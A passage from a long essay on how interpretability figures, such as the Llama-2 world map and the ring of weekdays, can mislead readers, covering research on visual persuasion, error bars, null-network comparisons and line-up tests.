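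It is less clear whether pictures add anything to such text. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* describes research in which irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings and images had no further effect. It also lists several experiments that found the effect without pictures. But Medical Xpress (2018) reported a study in which irrelevant findings made articles seem more credible when accompanied by a colourful brain image, but not when described in words alone or with a bar graph.

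The wording around a figure probably deserves at least as much scrutiny as the picture. Phrases such as "literal world models" and "lobe" give readers an interpretation before they examine the dots. Unlike the extra sentences in these experiments, these phrases are claims about the result and could be right or wrong. But readers who don't know what a probe does may find them just as hard to discount.

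### Charts and existing attitudes

In these experiments, charts usually give readers new information, unlike brain images. People who change their minds after seeing a chart may therefore be responding to the data rather than to its presentation. To isolate the chart's effect, researchers need to present the same numbers in another form.

In 2014, Pandey and colleagues compared how charts and tables sway readers. Markant, Rogha and colleagues (2023) report in *When do data visualizations persuade?* that statistical evidence changed attitudes more among people without strong initial attitudes, and that charts were more persuasive than tables in that group.

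Markant and colleagues distinguished beliefs about a specific relationship, such as whether places with more vaccination have fewer deaths, from attitudes, which are general positions for or against something, such as vaccination. Participants reported both before and after looking at six scatterplots of real data on COVID-19 vaccination and six on labour unions. Their beliefs moved towards the data, but less when the data contradicted a strong attitude. Their attitudes showed little sign of systematic change.

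Readers' existing opinions of language models may affect how much the Llama-2 map sways them. Several of the map's critics accepted that a probe decodes longitude with a high R² but still thought that language models are stochastic parrots. Readers with no settled opinion are probably the easiest to sway, and they are also the least likely to know where the map's borders came from.

People's existing beliefs about two variables can also lead them to overestimate or underestimate the correlation in a scatterplot, according to research cited by Stokes, Bearfield and Hearst (2024) in *The Role of Text in Visualizations*. Readers who expect a language model to have learned geography may likewise see a clearer map in the same plot than other readers do.

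### Notes, lines and colours that direct attention

Stokes and colleagues tested whether text on a chart can change how people read it. Their charts showed a contest between Blue and Green. Blue had been ahead throughout, but Green was rising steadily, and in earlier research people had split about evenly over who would win next. Stokes and colleagues added titles or notes that favoured one side, such as "Year after year, Blue has received more votes".

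The text had little effect on predictions. In about half of the comparisons, people predicted the side favoured by the text slightly more often than the other side. In the first study, with 640 participants, it made no difference whether the text was in the title or next to the data. In the second study, more heavily slanted wording didn't make people surer of their predictions.

Their opinion of the author did change. In both studies, people consistently noticed which side the text favoured and thought the chart's author favoured it too. Those whose own prediction went against the text saw more bias than those who agreed with it, so people may be worse at spotting slanted text when it supports what they already think.

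The small effect on predictions may not extend to interpretability. Anyone could check the note about Blue against the chart, but readers of a plot of a model's features need the authors' labels to know what the dots mean, and can't see for themselves that a cluster is about maths. The text could influence them much more because they have less to check it against.

Stokes and colleagues also review some more worrying earlier experiments, in which slanted titles distorted what people later recalled as a chart's main message, sometimes to the point of contradicting it. In another experiment, people who had read a story about one pattern in a chart found that pattern more prominent and overlooked others. Exaggerated titles didn't affect answers to specific questions about the data, but they could draw attention away from the axes.

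The result about overlooked patterns is especially relevant to the ring of weekdays. Once readers learn that the dots form a ring in calendar order, they are less likely to wonder about the scatter around each dot or the components missing from the plot.

Lines added to a chart may have a similar effect. Guo, Stasko and Endert (2024), in *What We Augment When We Augment Visualizations*, warn that a threshold line could make readers focus too much on data near it, and that coloured highlights could make them overrate whatever is coloured. They did not test this, because their study was about how people draw. Twelve participants marked up printed charts to express statements about a chain of shops. Even for ranges, such as a forecast that each shop's revenue would be $10,000 per month, plus or minus $5,000, participants preferred drawing lines to shading an area. People who make figures may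 also prefer lines, which can make a vague boundary look exact.

The scatterplots in the experiment by Markant and colleagues all had a line of best fit, so the results don't show what the line added. A cleaner test would be to show people the same dots with and without the line, then ask them how strong the relationship is and what lies between the dots. The same test would work for the curve through the seven days of the week.

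Style affects credibility too. In *Visualizing Trust*, Song, Cho and colleagues changed one feature of a bar chart at a time and asked people how credible the chart's message was. People found colour charts more credible than greyscale ones, and found charts with hand-drawn lettering or cartoon-like bars less credible. The paper's abstract says that bars made from pictures of objects raised credibility, but its opening figure says that they lowered it.

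These results complicate a suggestion that Guo and colleagues pass on, to draw added marks in a sketchier style so that readers can tell them from the data. Hand-drawn borders on the Llama-2 map would probably have made it clearer that someone had added them, but they might also have made the dots, the part of the map that Gurnee and Tegmark had measured, seem less trustworthy. However, Song and colleagues tested pairs of charts side by side, and the brain-image experiments suggest that people who see only one version may react less strongly.

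### Animated and static displays

Animation has a poor record in tests of accuracy. *Graphical Perception in Animated Bar Charts* (2016) describes an experiment by Robertson and colleagues on bubble charts, where each bubble might represent a country and move as the years pass. People who analysed trends with the animation were slower and less accurate than people who used static alternatives. One alternative drew each bubble's whole path at once, and another showed a series of small charts side by side. The paper also cites a survey by Tversky that found no case where animation did better than a carefully designed static diagram.

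Viewers can look back at an earlier stage in a static series, but they have to remember it in an animation. Some animations do help with the narrower task of keeping track of objects as a chart changes from one layout to another. In one set of experiments, breaking the movement into simple stages reduced tracking errors.

*Motion-based visual encoding can improve performance on perceptual tasks* (2024) summarises earlier research in which people preferred animated charts, found them more engaging and tended to feel more confident when learning from them. Higher confidence combined with lower accuracy is worrying, though the two findings don't necessarily come from the same experiments. The best evidence would measure confidence and accuracy in the same people.

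The benefits for memory are less certain. *Reviving Static Charts into Live Charts* (2023) compared static charts, animated charts and "Live Charts", which combine animation with spoken narration. People found both moving formats more interesting than the static one. They rated Live Charts as significantly more memorable than static charts, but their ratings of animated and static charts did not differ significantly. These ratings may not match what people would later remember.

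Animation also added nothing in *Using Illustrations to Communicate Differential Privacy Trust Models* (2022), which tested ways to explain a method for protecting personal data. The researchers suggest that the accompanying text already contained everything important. The animations also played automatically, so viewers couldn't pause to take in each step.

Movement can put people off. *Understanding the Impact of Spatial Immersion in Web Data Stories* (2024) compared static, animated and three-dimensional versions of news-style data stories, and some participants found the movement distracting. One called the animated version "too gimmicky to be trustworthy". Another suspected that a flashy presentation might mean the author had something to hide. But participants described the three-dimensional versions as both deceptive and relatively convincing, so suspicion of a design doesn't always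 stop people from finding it convincing.

Between them, these experiments measured how well people read trends, tracked moving objects or understood an explanation, and how much they liked or trusted what they saw. The animation of the Llama-2 map raises a different problem, because viewers can follow every dot correctly and still conclude that the model assembles a map layer by layer. A row of still panels, each labelled with its layer and R², would make it easier to see that each picture comes from a separate probe, but these experiments don't show whether it would change what viewers conclude about the model.

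### Applying this to interpretability figures

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and people recruited online, while interpretability papers are written for specialists. The results from Väth and colleagues suggest that specialists are harder to impress, though even some experienced neuroscientists gave high ratings to explanations that only restated the finding. Expertise in one subject also may not carry over to another. A linguist or cognitive scientist looking at a plot of Llama-2's activations may know no more about ridge probes than the general public does, and many of the people who saw the map on X had no training in either field.

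A figure may be more persuasive when it shows something familiar. Michael and colleagues speculate that brain images have little effect because most people can't connect a picture of the frontal lobes with anything they know, so it helps them no more than an ink blot would. Nearly everyone recognises a world map or the order of the weekdays. If the speculation is right, figures that show these should be more persuasive than brain scans, and an unlabelled t-SNE cloud should be less so. This is a guess, but it is a good reason not to treat the weak results for brain images as evidence that the Llama-2 map is harmless.

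Interpretability figures also differ from the brain images because they are often part of the evidence. The brain images repeated information from the text, so any increase in agreement was a bias. But readers who believe a paper more after seeing held-out cities fall near their true locations are reasoning well. An experiment on interpretability figures can't simply count a rise in belief as an error, so it needs questions with known answers, such as whether the borders in the figure came from the model or where the probe would put a country missing from its training data.

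Schuff and colleagues came close to this with their heat maps and bar charts of identical scores, because they measured both how predictable a program seemed and how well people predicted it. The same approach would work for the map of the world. Researchers could randomly assign readers to see the published map, the same dots without borders, or the dots in a single colour, and ask everyone the same questions. They would need about 400 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions. They should also test several figures, such as a ring of weekdays and a circuit diagram, given how much results varied between topics in the study by Väth and colleagues.

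## Error bars and what readers infer from them

Two charts of the same data can have error bars that differ in length by a factor of 20, because authors use the same mark for different quantities. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of the error bars in *Nature Methods* papers from 2012. Of these, 49% showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations, and 5% had no stated meaning. A reader who mistakes standard errors for standard deviations, or the reverse, can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate chart.

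### Four quantities an error bar can show

Suppose a probe predicts the locations of 400 cities. The most direct way to display its errors is to show how far each prediction is from the city's true location, as the grey lines on jacob_drori's flat map do.

These distances vary from city to city. The usual measure of spread between items is the standard deviation:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

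The average distance is also uncertain, because another sample of 400 cities would give a slightly different average. The standard error estimates how much such averages would vary:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With more cities, the standard deviation approaches a fixed value, while the standard error keeps shrinking towards zero. A 95% confidence interval for an average extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of that average.

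Finally, researchers can retrain the probe or the network and see how much the result changes. They usually vary the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. Papers often average only a few runs, which makes short bars especially misleading. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* points out that a bar of one standard error each way is a 68% confidence interval for a large sample, but only a 58% interval for three values. A 95% interval based on three runs must extend 4.3 standard errors each way.

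A result can also be stable and wrong. If a probe puts New York 550 kilometres out to sea every time researchers retrain it, the error bar for variation across runs will be tiny.

### Ten standard errors apart, but hard to tell apart

Suppose researchers score 400 sentences about pain and 400 control sentences along some direction in a network's activations. The pain sentences score half a standard deviation higher on average. Each average has a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.05 standard deviations, so the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.1 to 0.1 for the controls and from 0.4 to 0.6 for the pain sentences. Plotted on a chart, these intervals make the two groups look completely separate.

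Now pick one sentence at random from each group. If the scores are normally distributed, the difference between the two has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The chance that the pain sentence scores higher is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.354) \approx 0.64$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. So the pain sentence wins only about 64% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. Collecting more sentences makes the chart look more impressive but doesn't change this chance:

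| Sentences in each group | Standard error | Gap between the averages, in standard errors | Chance that the pain sentence scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 64% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 10 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 50 | 64% |

The probability of superiority is the chance that a random score from one group is higher than a random score from another. Eckles (2023), in *confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority*, notes that it equals the area under the curve, a common score for classifiers. Static word embeddings scored at least 85% on real pain sentences, which requires the group means to be at least about 1.5 standard deviations apart if the scores are normally distributed.

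Eckles also warns against reading the chance that a random treated individual outscores a random untreated one as the share of individuals that the treatment helps, and gives an example from Hand. In interpretability, an intervention on a model might change the scores of three prompts from 5 to 0, from 1 to 2, and from 3 to 4. Two of the three scores rise, but a random score from after the intervention beats a random score from before it in only three of nine pairings. Researchers who test the same prompts before and after an intervention should therefore plot the change for each prompt.

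### Boulders on ice

Hofman and colleagues tested how the choice of error bar affects laypeople. They told participants to imagine a contest in which whoever slides a boulder farthest across the ice wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, while the standard one slid 100. Individual slides had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win about 57% of the time.

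Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the averages, based on 1,000 slides, which extended about 1 metre each way. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover most individual slides and extended 30 metres each way. The researchers analysed the answers of 1,743 people:

| Average answer | Confidence intervals | Prediction intervals | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with the special boulder | 86% | 67% | 57% |
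| Price they would pay for it | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |
| Price when the caption explained both intervals | 72 | 54 | 17.5 |

The correct price is calculated for a player who cares only about average winnings. Explaining both intervals in the caption reduced the difference in estimated chances from 1.29 to 0.40 standard deviations. Captions can therefore help a good deal, but the picture still had an effect.

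The two charts also had different vertical axes, from 99 to 105 metres for the confidence intervals and from 70 to 130 for the prediction intervals. In a second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, Hofman and colleagues therefore added a chart with confidence intervals on the wider axis. People who saw it offered 70 Ice Dollars on average, halfway between the 88 offered with the narrower axis and the 52 offered with prediction intervals. But their estimates of the chance of winning were barely better than those of people who saw the narrower axis.

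Participants also placed 100 balls into bins to show the distribution of slides they expected. People who had seen confidence intervals produced distributions with a standard deviation of about 11 metres, well below the true 15.3. They had evidently mistaken uncertainty about the average for the spread of individual slides.

Another group saw an animation that showed one random slide of each boulder at a time, 2.5 times a second. They did about as well as people who saw prediction intervals. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, had found that people compared two or three quantities more accurately with such animations than with error bars. These animations have a better record than most animated charts, perhaps because viewers can count how often each boulder wins.

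The questions in these experiments were about individual slides, which favors prediction intervals. A reader who wants to know whether the special boulder is any better on average needs the confidence interval, because a prediction interval looks much the same after 50 slides as after 1,000.

Drawing the whole distribution doesn't always help either. In *A New Way to Look at the Data*, Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) showed 291 people graphs of pairs of groups and asked how similar the groups were, from 0 to 100. For groups half a standard deviation apart, whose distributions overlap by 80%, the average answer was 78 for overlapping curves, 65 for bars with confidence intervals and 57 for overlapping histograms. These answers are only a rough guide to accuracy, because "similar" doesn't have to mean "overlapping". Still, the histograms made the groups seem less alike than the bars did, even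 though they contained more information.

Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, tested four displays of uncertainty with and without averages marked, and found that adding the averages slightly biased people's estimates and decisions. They warn that people may judge an effect by the distance between marks and overlook the uncertainty. A plot of the seven weekday averages in a ring shows only those distances and no uncertainty.

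### Experts make the same mistake

Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023), in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, ran three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants saw the same findings with uncertainty about the average, with the spread of outcomes, or with both. Showing only uncertainty about the average could lead even these experts to significantly overestimate treatment effects. Showing both made their perceptions more accurate and, on average, left their other impressions of the results unchanged.

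For the data scientists and faculty, the main example came from a published experiment. Players of a violent video game gave an opponent longer blasts of noise than players of a peaceful one, averaging 6.81 and 6.65 on a logarithmic scale. The published numbers imply a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations, so a random player of the violent game would give the longer blast about 59% of the time. Eckles agrees that experts confuse the two kinds of uncertainty, but he doubts that this experiment established any difference at all, and plotting every player's result wouldn't fix that problem. The p-value was 0.03, and the effect appeared only for some trials and only for the length of the noise.

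Researchers also misjudge whether a difference is statistically significant. Many check whether the error bars overlap, which can mislead them in both directions. In the example with 400 sentences in each group, a difference between the averages is significant at the usual threshold once it exceeds 0.14 standard deviations. Bars of one standard error stop overlapping at 0.10, before the difference is significant, and 95% confidence intervals keep overlapping until 0.20, after it has become significant.

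Hofman and colleagues cite a study in which most of the psychologists, neuroscientists and medical researchers tested didn't understand how overlap between error bars relates to statistical significance. *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing* cites a lower figure of 31.5% for published authors who misread error bars.

### Why authors leave uncertainty out

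For *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, Hullman (2019) collected 612 charts from news outlets, research organisations and statistical agencies. Of these, 449 encouraged readers to draw conclusions beyond the data shown, but only 14 of those (3%) displayed any uncertainty.

She also surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others. Most thought charts should show uncertainty more often, yet nearly half had planned or tried to include it in a chart in the past year and then left it out. Of the 85 who gave reasons, 62% didn't want to confuse or overwhelm readers, 47% didn't have the information, 26% didn't know how to calculate it, and 17% didn't want to make the data seem questionable. Hullman recruited them through Twitter, so they had probably thought about uncertainty more than most people who make charts.

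In interviews, several of 13 prominent designers argued that readers don't need to see uncertainty because someone has already checked that the pattern is real. One journalist joked that "we only show it when we want to conclude the opposite". A survey respondent admitted leaving uncertainty out because it "seemed too big", though readers most need to see it when it is large.

Interpretability researchers usually have the data and skills to calculate uncertainty, so the second and third reasons apply less to them. Retraining a large model may still cost too much, however. Researchers may also worry that error bars will make a figure less clear, but Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that showing more uncertainty needn't damage readers' general impression of the work.

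Nobody seems to have published a count of how often interpretability papers report uncertainty. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes that researchers usually summarise intervention experiments with a single estimate. When Asiaee calculated confidence intervals for such experiments, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable single estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

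The closest counts cover human evaluation and overstated claims, not error bars. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%, included any evaluation with people. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) measured how often claims are worded more strongly than the causal evidence supports, and found an average rate of 64% in 16 papers on circuits. A language model made the main annotations, and the paper warns against treating the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

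### Error displays for interpretability figures

Each type of figure needs a different error display:

| Figure | Possible error display | Variation it should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's accuracy | Individual errors, plus an interval for the overall score | Test items, groups such as countries, prompts, layers, training data |
| Heat map | A second panel showing how much each pixel's score varies | Retrained networks, settings of the method |
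| Projection | Individual activations, plus several redrawn plots | Items, prompts, seeds and settings of the projection |
| Named feature | How often the label fits at each strength of response, with intervals | Texts, labelling models, retrained autoencoders |

The easiest way to compute error bars for a probe is the bootstrap. Researchers draw items at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until they have a new set of the same size, and then recalculate the score. They repeat this many times. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) uses 1,000 resamples to get 95% intervals for its probes.

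An interval of this kind can be far too narrow if the items come in groups. The probe tends to make similar errors for places in the same country, so 100 French towns are not 100 independent tests. If each group has *m* items and errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Barenholtz's 6,690 test places average about 25 per country or territory. If errors within a country had a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error would be about 3.6 times the one calculated by treating places as independent, and the 6,690 places would be equivalent to only about 500 independent ones. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole countries. Even then, the interval wouldn't indicate how well the probe performs on a continent missing from its training data, where Llama-2-7B's R² fell below zero.

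Changing the seed does not change a ridge probe, because the formula gives the same weights every time, so researchers have to vary the places in the training set instead. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* notes that ordinary confidence intervals leave out variation from choices in the analysis. The choice of layer is one of these. If all 80 layers of a model were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best score would on average be about 2.4 standard errors too high. The real exaggeration would be smaller, because neighbouring layers give similar results on the same items, but plotting every layer avoids it.

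Readers also learn little about individual places from a narrow interval for R², just as people learned little about individual slides from a narrow confidence interval. Bars of one standard deviation don't work well for a map, because a few huge misses stretch them. In the earlier example of 95 small misses and five huge ones, the average miss is about 10 degrees and the standard deviation is about 20, so the bar would extend below zero. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which reports skewed errors for 90 models, gives the median and the range of the middle half instead.

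*Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases* (2020) made heat-map explanations with four seeds and mapped each pixel's standard deviation. It also divided this by the average score and reported that the seeds agreed best in the most important areas. The division partly produces that result, because a standard deviation of 0.05 is 50% of a score of 0.1 but only 6% of a score of 0.8. The plain standard deviation is therefore the better guide to where the map might change.

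This uncertainty is probably clearer in a separate panel than as blurred or faded colours in the heat map itself. Heat maps already use colour and transparency for other purposes, and *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians' Understanding of Measurement Error* describes a study in which most teachers found blur and colour confusing as signs of uncertainty in test scores.

The textbook chapter *Visualizing uncertainty* observes that readers tend to take the positions of plotted points as exact, and the same is true of dots in a projection. Standard error bars would do little to correct this in the ring of weekdays. Gupta and colleagues had about 4,700 excerpts for each day, with a scatter of 0.65 of the ring's radius. If that scatter is a standard deviation, the standard error of each day's average is about 0.01 of the radius. The dot would hide an error bar that short, so readers need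 to see the individual activations to notice how much the days overlap.

Error bars across repeated runs don't work for t-SNE, because its plots can rotate from one run to the next. Plots from several runs side by side would show whether the same clusters reappear.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports two kinds of variation in the scores of its automatic feature labels. Across four seeds, which also changed the sample of features, one score averaged 41.05 with a standard deviation of 0.99. A 95% interval for that average would extend about 1.6 points each way. In a separate test on another model, the paper's labels scored 24.5 points higher on the same measure than Neuronpedia's labels for the same features, with an interval from 20.2 to 28.8.

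These intervals support the claim that the new labels score better, but they don't cover the variation that comes from producing or scoring labels differently. That variation could matter more than the variation between seeds, since *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in automatic label scores to choices in the pipeline. Readers also can't judge from an interval for the average score whether the label on a particular feature is right. For that they need the feature's own results, including the texts where the label failed.

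## Presentation rules and the evidence for them

Six presentation rules would prevent more misreadings of interpretability figures than error bars can. Error bars wouldn't show that the borders on the Llama-2 map came from an atlas, or that word counts alone can arrange the months in a circle.

| Rule | Error it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Print a null figure beside the real one | Crediting the model with structure that comes from the method or the input | Space, and arguments about which null is fair |
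| Make reference marks look different from model output, or show the figure first without them | Taking borders, colours or joining lines for something the model learned | A plainer figure that takes longer to understand |
| Draw the error of each prediction | Assuming that a recognisable shape means accurate items | Clutter |
| Add random examples to the top ones | Believing that a feature responds to only one thing | Longer and messier galleries |
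| Pair an animation with still frames on fixed axes and a null animation | Seeing the model build something when only the probe's score has risen | Extra work |
| State in the caption whether the claim is "decodable", "used" or "organised in this shape" | Sliding from a weak claim to a strong one | A duller caption |

Researchers don't seem to have tested any of these rules on readers of interpretability figures. The evidence comes from other kinds of chart and from cases where a null changed researchers' own conclusions. The evidence is strongest for null figures.

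### The salmon and the random network

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis method that was standard at the time found areas of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells the story and argues that interpretability has a similar problem.

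The salmon result came from running too many tests. A brain scan consists of thousands of small cubes called voxels, and the analysis tests each one for activity. If there are 50,000 voxels and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about 50 will look active even in a dead fish. The remedy is to require stronger evidence for each voxel as the number of tests grows.

As their version of the dead salmon, the researchers used the language model BERT with random weights. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and applied PCA at every layer. They checked whether each component correlated with the review's sentiment (positive or negative). Without a correction for the number of tests, some correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

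The researchers point out that a correction should remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss. Even a random network gives different words different numbers, so the probe can probably learn from the labels that "wonderful" goes with good reviews and "awful" with bad ones.

So the researchers propose comparing a trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. Run the same analysis on *B* null networks and calculate

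$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null networks that score at least as well as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The researchers used 100.

They first repeated the sentiment test on 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks, although the later layers came closer to doing so. A chart of these accuracies with a line at 50% would look like strong evidence that BERT works out sentiment. The same chart with the random networks' scores added would support a much weaker claim. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

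They also tested Gurnee and Tegmark's place names on Pythia-160m, a small language model. A probe on the input embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45. When the researchers kept those embeddings but randomised the rest of the network, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random networks' scores. Random networks of the same design tend to score almost alike, so a gap of many standard deviations can still be small in R². If the standard deviation were 0.003, the gap would be only 0.075.

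### Failures that a figure can and cannot reveal

The revised version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four kinds of failure. Better figures can help with three of them:

| Failure | Example | What a better figure can do |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result depends on the seed, sample or settings, or on uncorrected tests | t-SNE draws clusters from random points at a low perplexity | Show repeated runs and error displays |
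| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly | A flat longitude that can't wrap round at the date line | Show individual errors, which pile up where the fit is bad |
| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two probes that give the same Othello board but imply different internal codes | Very little |
| Mismatch: authors measure one thing and claim another | Decodable coordinates under the heading "world models" | Add a null figure and a precise caption |

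The researchers illustrate non-identifiability with a tiny model. Its input is 0 or 1, two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. So the output always equals the input. Someone who switches off B finds that the model still works perfectly and draws a circuit that runs through A. Someone else switches off A and draws a circuit through B. Both diagrams account for every output, so neither has any error for error bars to show. Choosing the simpler diagram doesn't help either, because each has one component.

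Interventions can distinguish these diagrams. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit through B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit through A in the same way, which leaves only the diagram with both components. A figure could report this experiment, but the original diagram, however it was drawn, could not have shown that the experiment was needed. In a large network, researchers often don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate circuits.

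For this reason, the proposal starts with declaring the task. Authors should state what questions an explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they score a wrong answer. The average error of an explanation *e* is then

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

Here *q* is a question drawn from the declared set μ, *q*(ℭ) is the real model's answer, *S*ₑ(*q*) is the explanation's answer, and *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. If even the best available explanation has a large error, the chosen type of explanation is unsuitable. If several explanations tie for the smallest error, the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. In the tiny model, the circuits through A, through B and through both all have an error of 0 when the only question is what the model outputs.

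Authors should also report how uncertain the explanation is and test it against null networks. If explanations tie, authors should report them all, which for a circuit means printing each diagram. The researchers don't expect every paper to use their notation, but they do expect authors to be able to state these choices if asked.

This is sound advice, though the researchers call the test against random networks a low bar. Their framework shows when a task has no unique answer, but it doesn't replace the missing experiment.

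### Hiding the real plot among 19 others

A test against null networks needs a score, such as a probe's accuracy, but the evidence in a figure is often a shape that nobody thought to score beforehand. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) proposed a test for such cases, modelled on a police line-up.

In a line-up, researchers make 19 null plots by the same steps as the real plot, but from data without the structure in question. They put the real plot in a random position among them and ask someone who hasn't seen it to pick the plot that looks most different. If the real data have no more structure than the null data, the viewer picks the real plot with probability 1/20, so a correct pick has a p-value of 0.05. The formula for null networks, which uses a score instead of a viewer's judgment, gives the same p-value when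 *B* is 19 and the real network scores best.

The main advantage is that viewers don't have to know what to look for. They can also explain their choice afterwards. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) points out that this reveals which part of the display let them identify the real plot.

More viewers make the test sharper. If two of five independent viewers pick the real plot, the chance of at least that many correct picks by luck is

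$$1 - 0.95^5 - 5 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^4 \approx 0.023$$

But viewers who see the same 20 plots don't choose fully independently. If the real plot happens to have an odd outlier, they may all choose it for that reason. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) therefore collected 720 evaluations of line-ups that contained only null plots, to learn how people choose when there is nothing to find.

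Buja and colleagues also describe a training exercise called the Rorschach, after the inkblot test, in which people look at null plots and report what they see. *Graphical Inference for Infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with nine histograms of how accurately 500 people performed nine tasks. All nine come from the same flat distribution, yet it is easy to make up a story about each peak. Interpretability researchers could practice on t-SNE plots of random activations before looking at their own plots.

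Line-ups can detect real structure. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014) cites experiments by Majumder and colleagues in which line-ups were at least as powerful as a conventional test in some scenarios. They did much better when contaminated data violated the conventional test's assumptions.

*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* reports a much larger experiment with results less favorable to line-ups. In it, 443 participants made 7,974 evaluations of 1,152 line-ups. The plots showed the errors left over after fitting a straight line, and the real plot contained either a curve or an uneven spread. In the main comparison, conventional tests detected the curve in 69% of line-ups and viewers in 32%. For uneven spread, the figures were 76% and 56%. The researchers consider the viewers' lower detection rates an advantage, because the conventional tests often flagged departures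 too small to matter. But the lower rates also mean that when viewers fail to pick out the real plot, this is weak evidence that the structure is absent. The plots had at most 300 points, so the results may not apply to a map with thousands of overlapping dots.

### Line-ups for projections

Buja and colleagues applied their test to a projection of 72 leukaemia patients with 3,571 gene measurements each. A search algorithm had found the two-dimensional view that best separated three types of leukaemia. To make the null plots, they shuffled the diagnoses among the patients and reran the search after each shuffle. Rerunning it is essential because the search will find some separation even in shuffled data.

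Course slides from CUSO (2015), a group of Swiss universities, show what can go wrong without such a check by reproducing a projection of 48 wasps from four groups, based on 40 randomly selected gene measurements. With 47 measurements, the method could in general separate any grouping of 48 wasps perfectly, so even with 40 it has a lot of freedom to separate arbitrary groups. *Using visual statistical inference to better understand random class separations* (Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues, 2015) used line-ups to study this problem. A plot of a probe's output on its own training items can also show separation that the probe produced by fitting those items.

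For a PCA or t-SNE plot coloured by topic, the positions don't depend on the labels, so authors only need to shuffle the colours to make the null plots. This tests whether position is related to topic, but not whether the clumps are real, because every plot in the line-up has the same clumps. Testing the clumps requires null plots made from new data, such as random points with the same overall spread in each direction. If authors want a number instead of a viewer's judgement, *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013) offers a test that shuffles the labels and recomputes the projection each time.

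A line-up would reveal that the Llama-2 map can't show whether the probe puts African cities in the right parts of Africa. An obvious null would swap the predictions among African places, giving Lagos the dot for Cairo and so on. But Gurnee and Tegmark's large world map has no place names, and its colours show only the continent, so all 20 maps in the line-up would look identical. The evidence that the probe distinguishes Lagos from Cairo comes from the R².

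A line from each predicted location to the true one would fix this. In the shuffled maps, long lines would criss-cross Africa, while in the real map most lines should be short. This is the best argument for drawing individual errors, because without them the map can't show whether each dot is in the right place.

### Evidence for the other rules

Showing a figure without borders or joining lines should help readers notice what those marks add, but the evidence is indirect. In *Debunking strategies for misleading bar charts*, Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues (2022) showed 441 people bar charts whose vertical axes didn't start at zero, which made differences of 10% to 20% look large. Participants rated the size of the differences from 0 to 100. They then saw one of four corrections: an accurate version of the chart, a visual cue, an explanation in words or a warning. Ratings fell by 12 points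 on average. When participants saw the misleading charts again a week later, their ratings were still 6 points lower than at first.

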